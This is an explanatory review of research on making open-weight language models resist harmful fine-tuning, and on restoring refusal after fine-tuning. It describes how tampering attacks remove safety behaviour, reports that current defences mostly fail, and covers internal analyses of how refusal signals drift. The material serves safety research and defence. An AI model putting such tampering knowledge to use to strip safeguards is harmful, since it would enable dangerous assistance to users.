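Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it, so some developers try to make models resistant to harmful retraining before releasing them. Tamper-resistant training typically simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack has little effect. Papers that propose such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training. When other researchers test them, the best withstand only several hundred steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same limit.

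In *TamperBench*, the broadest comparison so far, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters to nine kinds of tampering and searched for the most damaging settings of each. They scored replies to harmful requests from 0 (refusal or useless) to 1 (specific, convincing help), and discarded any attack that lowered a model's score on a knowledge test by more than a tenth. The most damaging remaining attack on each model produced a score above 0.74.

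Five of the 21 were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One was made with Yu and colleagues' method of training without the refusal signal, which had worked well against internal pushes and jailbreaks but gave no clear protection here. The version trained with a method called TAR did best, with a worst score 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. But it had lost much of its usefulness even before any tampering, scoring only 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the original.

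Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models, and none held up against the full set of attacks. When the researchers tuned two of the defences for a deliberately weakened attack, both did better against it. In the best case, the harm score after tampering fell from 0.56 to 0.07, but the tuned defences still failed against the full-strength version of the attack.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) describes its defence as slowing harmful fine-tuning, not preventing it, and found that two older methods reached similar levels of harm under the strongest attacks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that current safeguards typically fail across the full range of changes users can make to a model. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier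 open model whose developers had reported harmful fine-tuning tests before release.

Removing dangerous knowledge works better than protecting refusal. The Singapore document reports that a model whose pretraining data had been filtered to remove material on biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to learning that material later as models with defences added after pretraining. Filtering leaves the model with less to reveal, but it doesn't make refusal more stable.

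*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model's contents at release cannot guarantee how slowly it will change. For example, a network that multiplies its input by b and then by a outputs 0 for every input, both when a = 1 and b = 0 and when a = 100 and b = 0. If each version is trained for one step toward an output of 1 for an input of 1, using squared error (1 − ab)²/2 and a step size of 0.0001, b changes by 0.0001 × a. The output for that input is then 0.0001 in the first version and 1 in the second.

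| Starting weights | b after one step | Output after one step |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| a = 100, b = 0 | 0.01 | 1 |

The second version learns the task completely in one step, although the two versions' outputs were indistinguishable before training. Two chat models that refuse exactly the same requests could likewise differ greatly in how quickly training changes them.

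### What fine-tuning leaves behind

When a fine-tuned model refuses less, it may have stopped recognising harm, or it may recognise harm and answer anyway. Cao and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of the original models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied the classifiers unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, harmful and harmless requests remained at least 97% as far apart as before fine-tuning, even in a model that complied with 92% of harmful requests.

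The change appeared a few tokens later, at the last template token before the reply. There, the groups were typically 38% as far apart as before in models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in models where refusal had held. Harmful requests had moved toward the harmless ones, which had not moved. On a scale where 0 is the original average for harmless requests and 1 is the original average for harmful ones, requests that the models still refused were at 0.62 and those they answered were at 0.39.

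Part of this is a change of format, since new classifiers trained on each fine-tuned model recovered a separation of 67%. On requests from unfamiliar sources, the signal at the end of the request also weakened somewhat, to 84%. This pattern is what one would expect if fine-tuning left the refusal basin largely in place and sent fewer harmful requests into it, although Cao and colleagues do not claim that the drift causes the loss of refusal.

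### Restoring refusal without retraining

A repair method from November 2026 gives a more direct look at this possibility. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, worked on versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B that other developers had specialised in medicine, law or finance. They took the refusal direction r from the original chat model and made a small edit to the weights of one layer in the specialised model. The edit changes the layer's output h to

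h + βr

where β depends on how much of h lies among the patterns that harmful requests typically produce there. Harmful requests should therefore get a strong push toward refusal and harmless ones almost none. The calculation needs examples of harmful requests but no further training.

| Specialised model | Harmful replies in its own field, before → after | Success of one automated jailbreak, before → after | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
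|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 28.8% → 11.6% | 31% → 6% | +0.2 points |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0% → 6.5% | 66% → 43% | −0.8 |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5% → 7.1% | 62% → 47% | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0% → 5.4% | 36% → 0% | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8% → 7.0% | 66% → 1% | +1.3 |

The gains are large for Gemma and uneven for Llama. The Llama models had never stopped refusing plainly worded general harmful requests, so the method mostly restored their refusal of less direct ones. The harmless requests came from Alpaca, which contains few that sound dangerous, so the test may have missed some new over-refusal.

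In the medical Llama model, the researchers compared the original model's refusal direction with one measured in the specialised model. In an early version of the method, adding the original direction cut the jailbreak's success rate from 31% to 4%, while adding the new one cut it only to 25%. The later layers could evidently still turn the old signal into a refusal, so that part of the process had survived specialisation, and the edit supplied the signal.

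Chhabra and colleagues also traced where the refusal signal had weakened. The chosen layer wrote about a quarter less along the refusal direction than it had in the original model. Almost all of that loss came from weaker input from earlier layers rather than from changes in the layer's own weights. So the parts of the model that act on the refusal signal were largely intact, and the edit compensated for the weaker signal.

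This fits the drift that Cao and colleagues measured, but it doesn't show that a basin survived. Adding the refusal direction makes ordinary chat models refuse even harmless requests, so the specialised model's response to it shows only that the later layers can still read it. A stricter test would copy the original model's hidden state for a harmful request into the specialised model and check whether it still withstands the same pushes toward compliance.

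The models that Glass and colleagues fine-tuned are a clearer case of rebuilding. They began refusing again, even though training had reversed less than 1% of the edit that suppressed refusal. The weight changes along the edited direction were nearly at right angles to the pattern the edit had removed, so the models must have recovered refusal by another route. The researchers did not trace that route, which could run through old circuits the edit had missed or through new ones.
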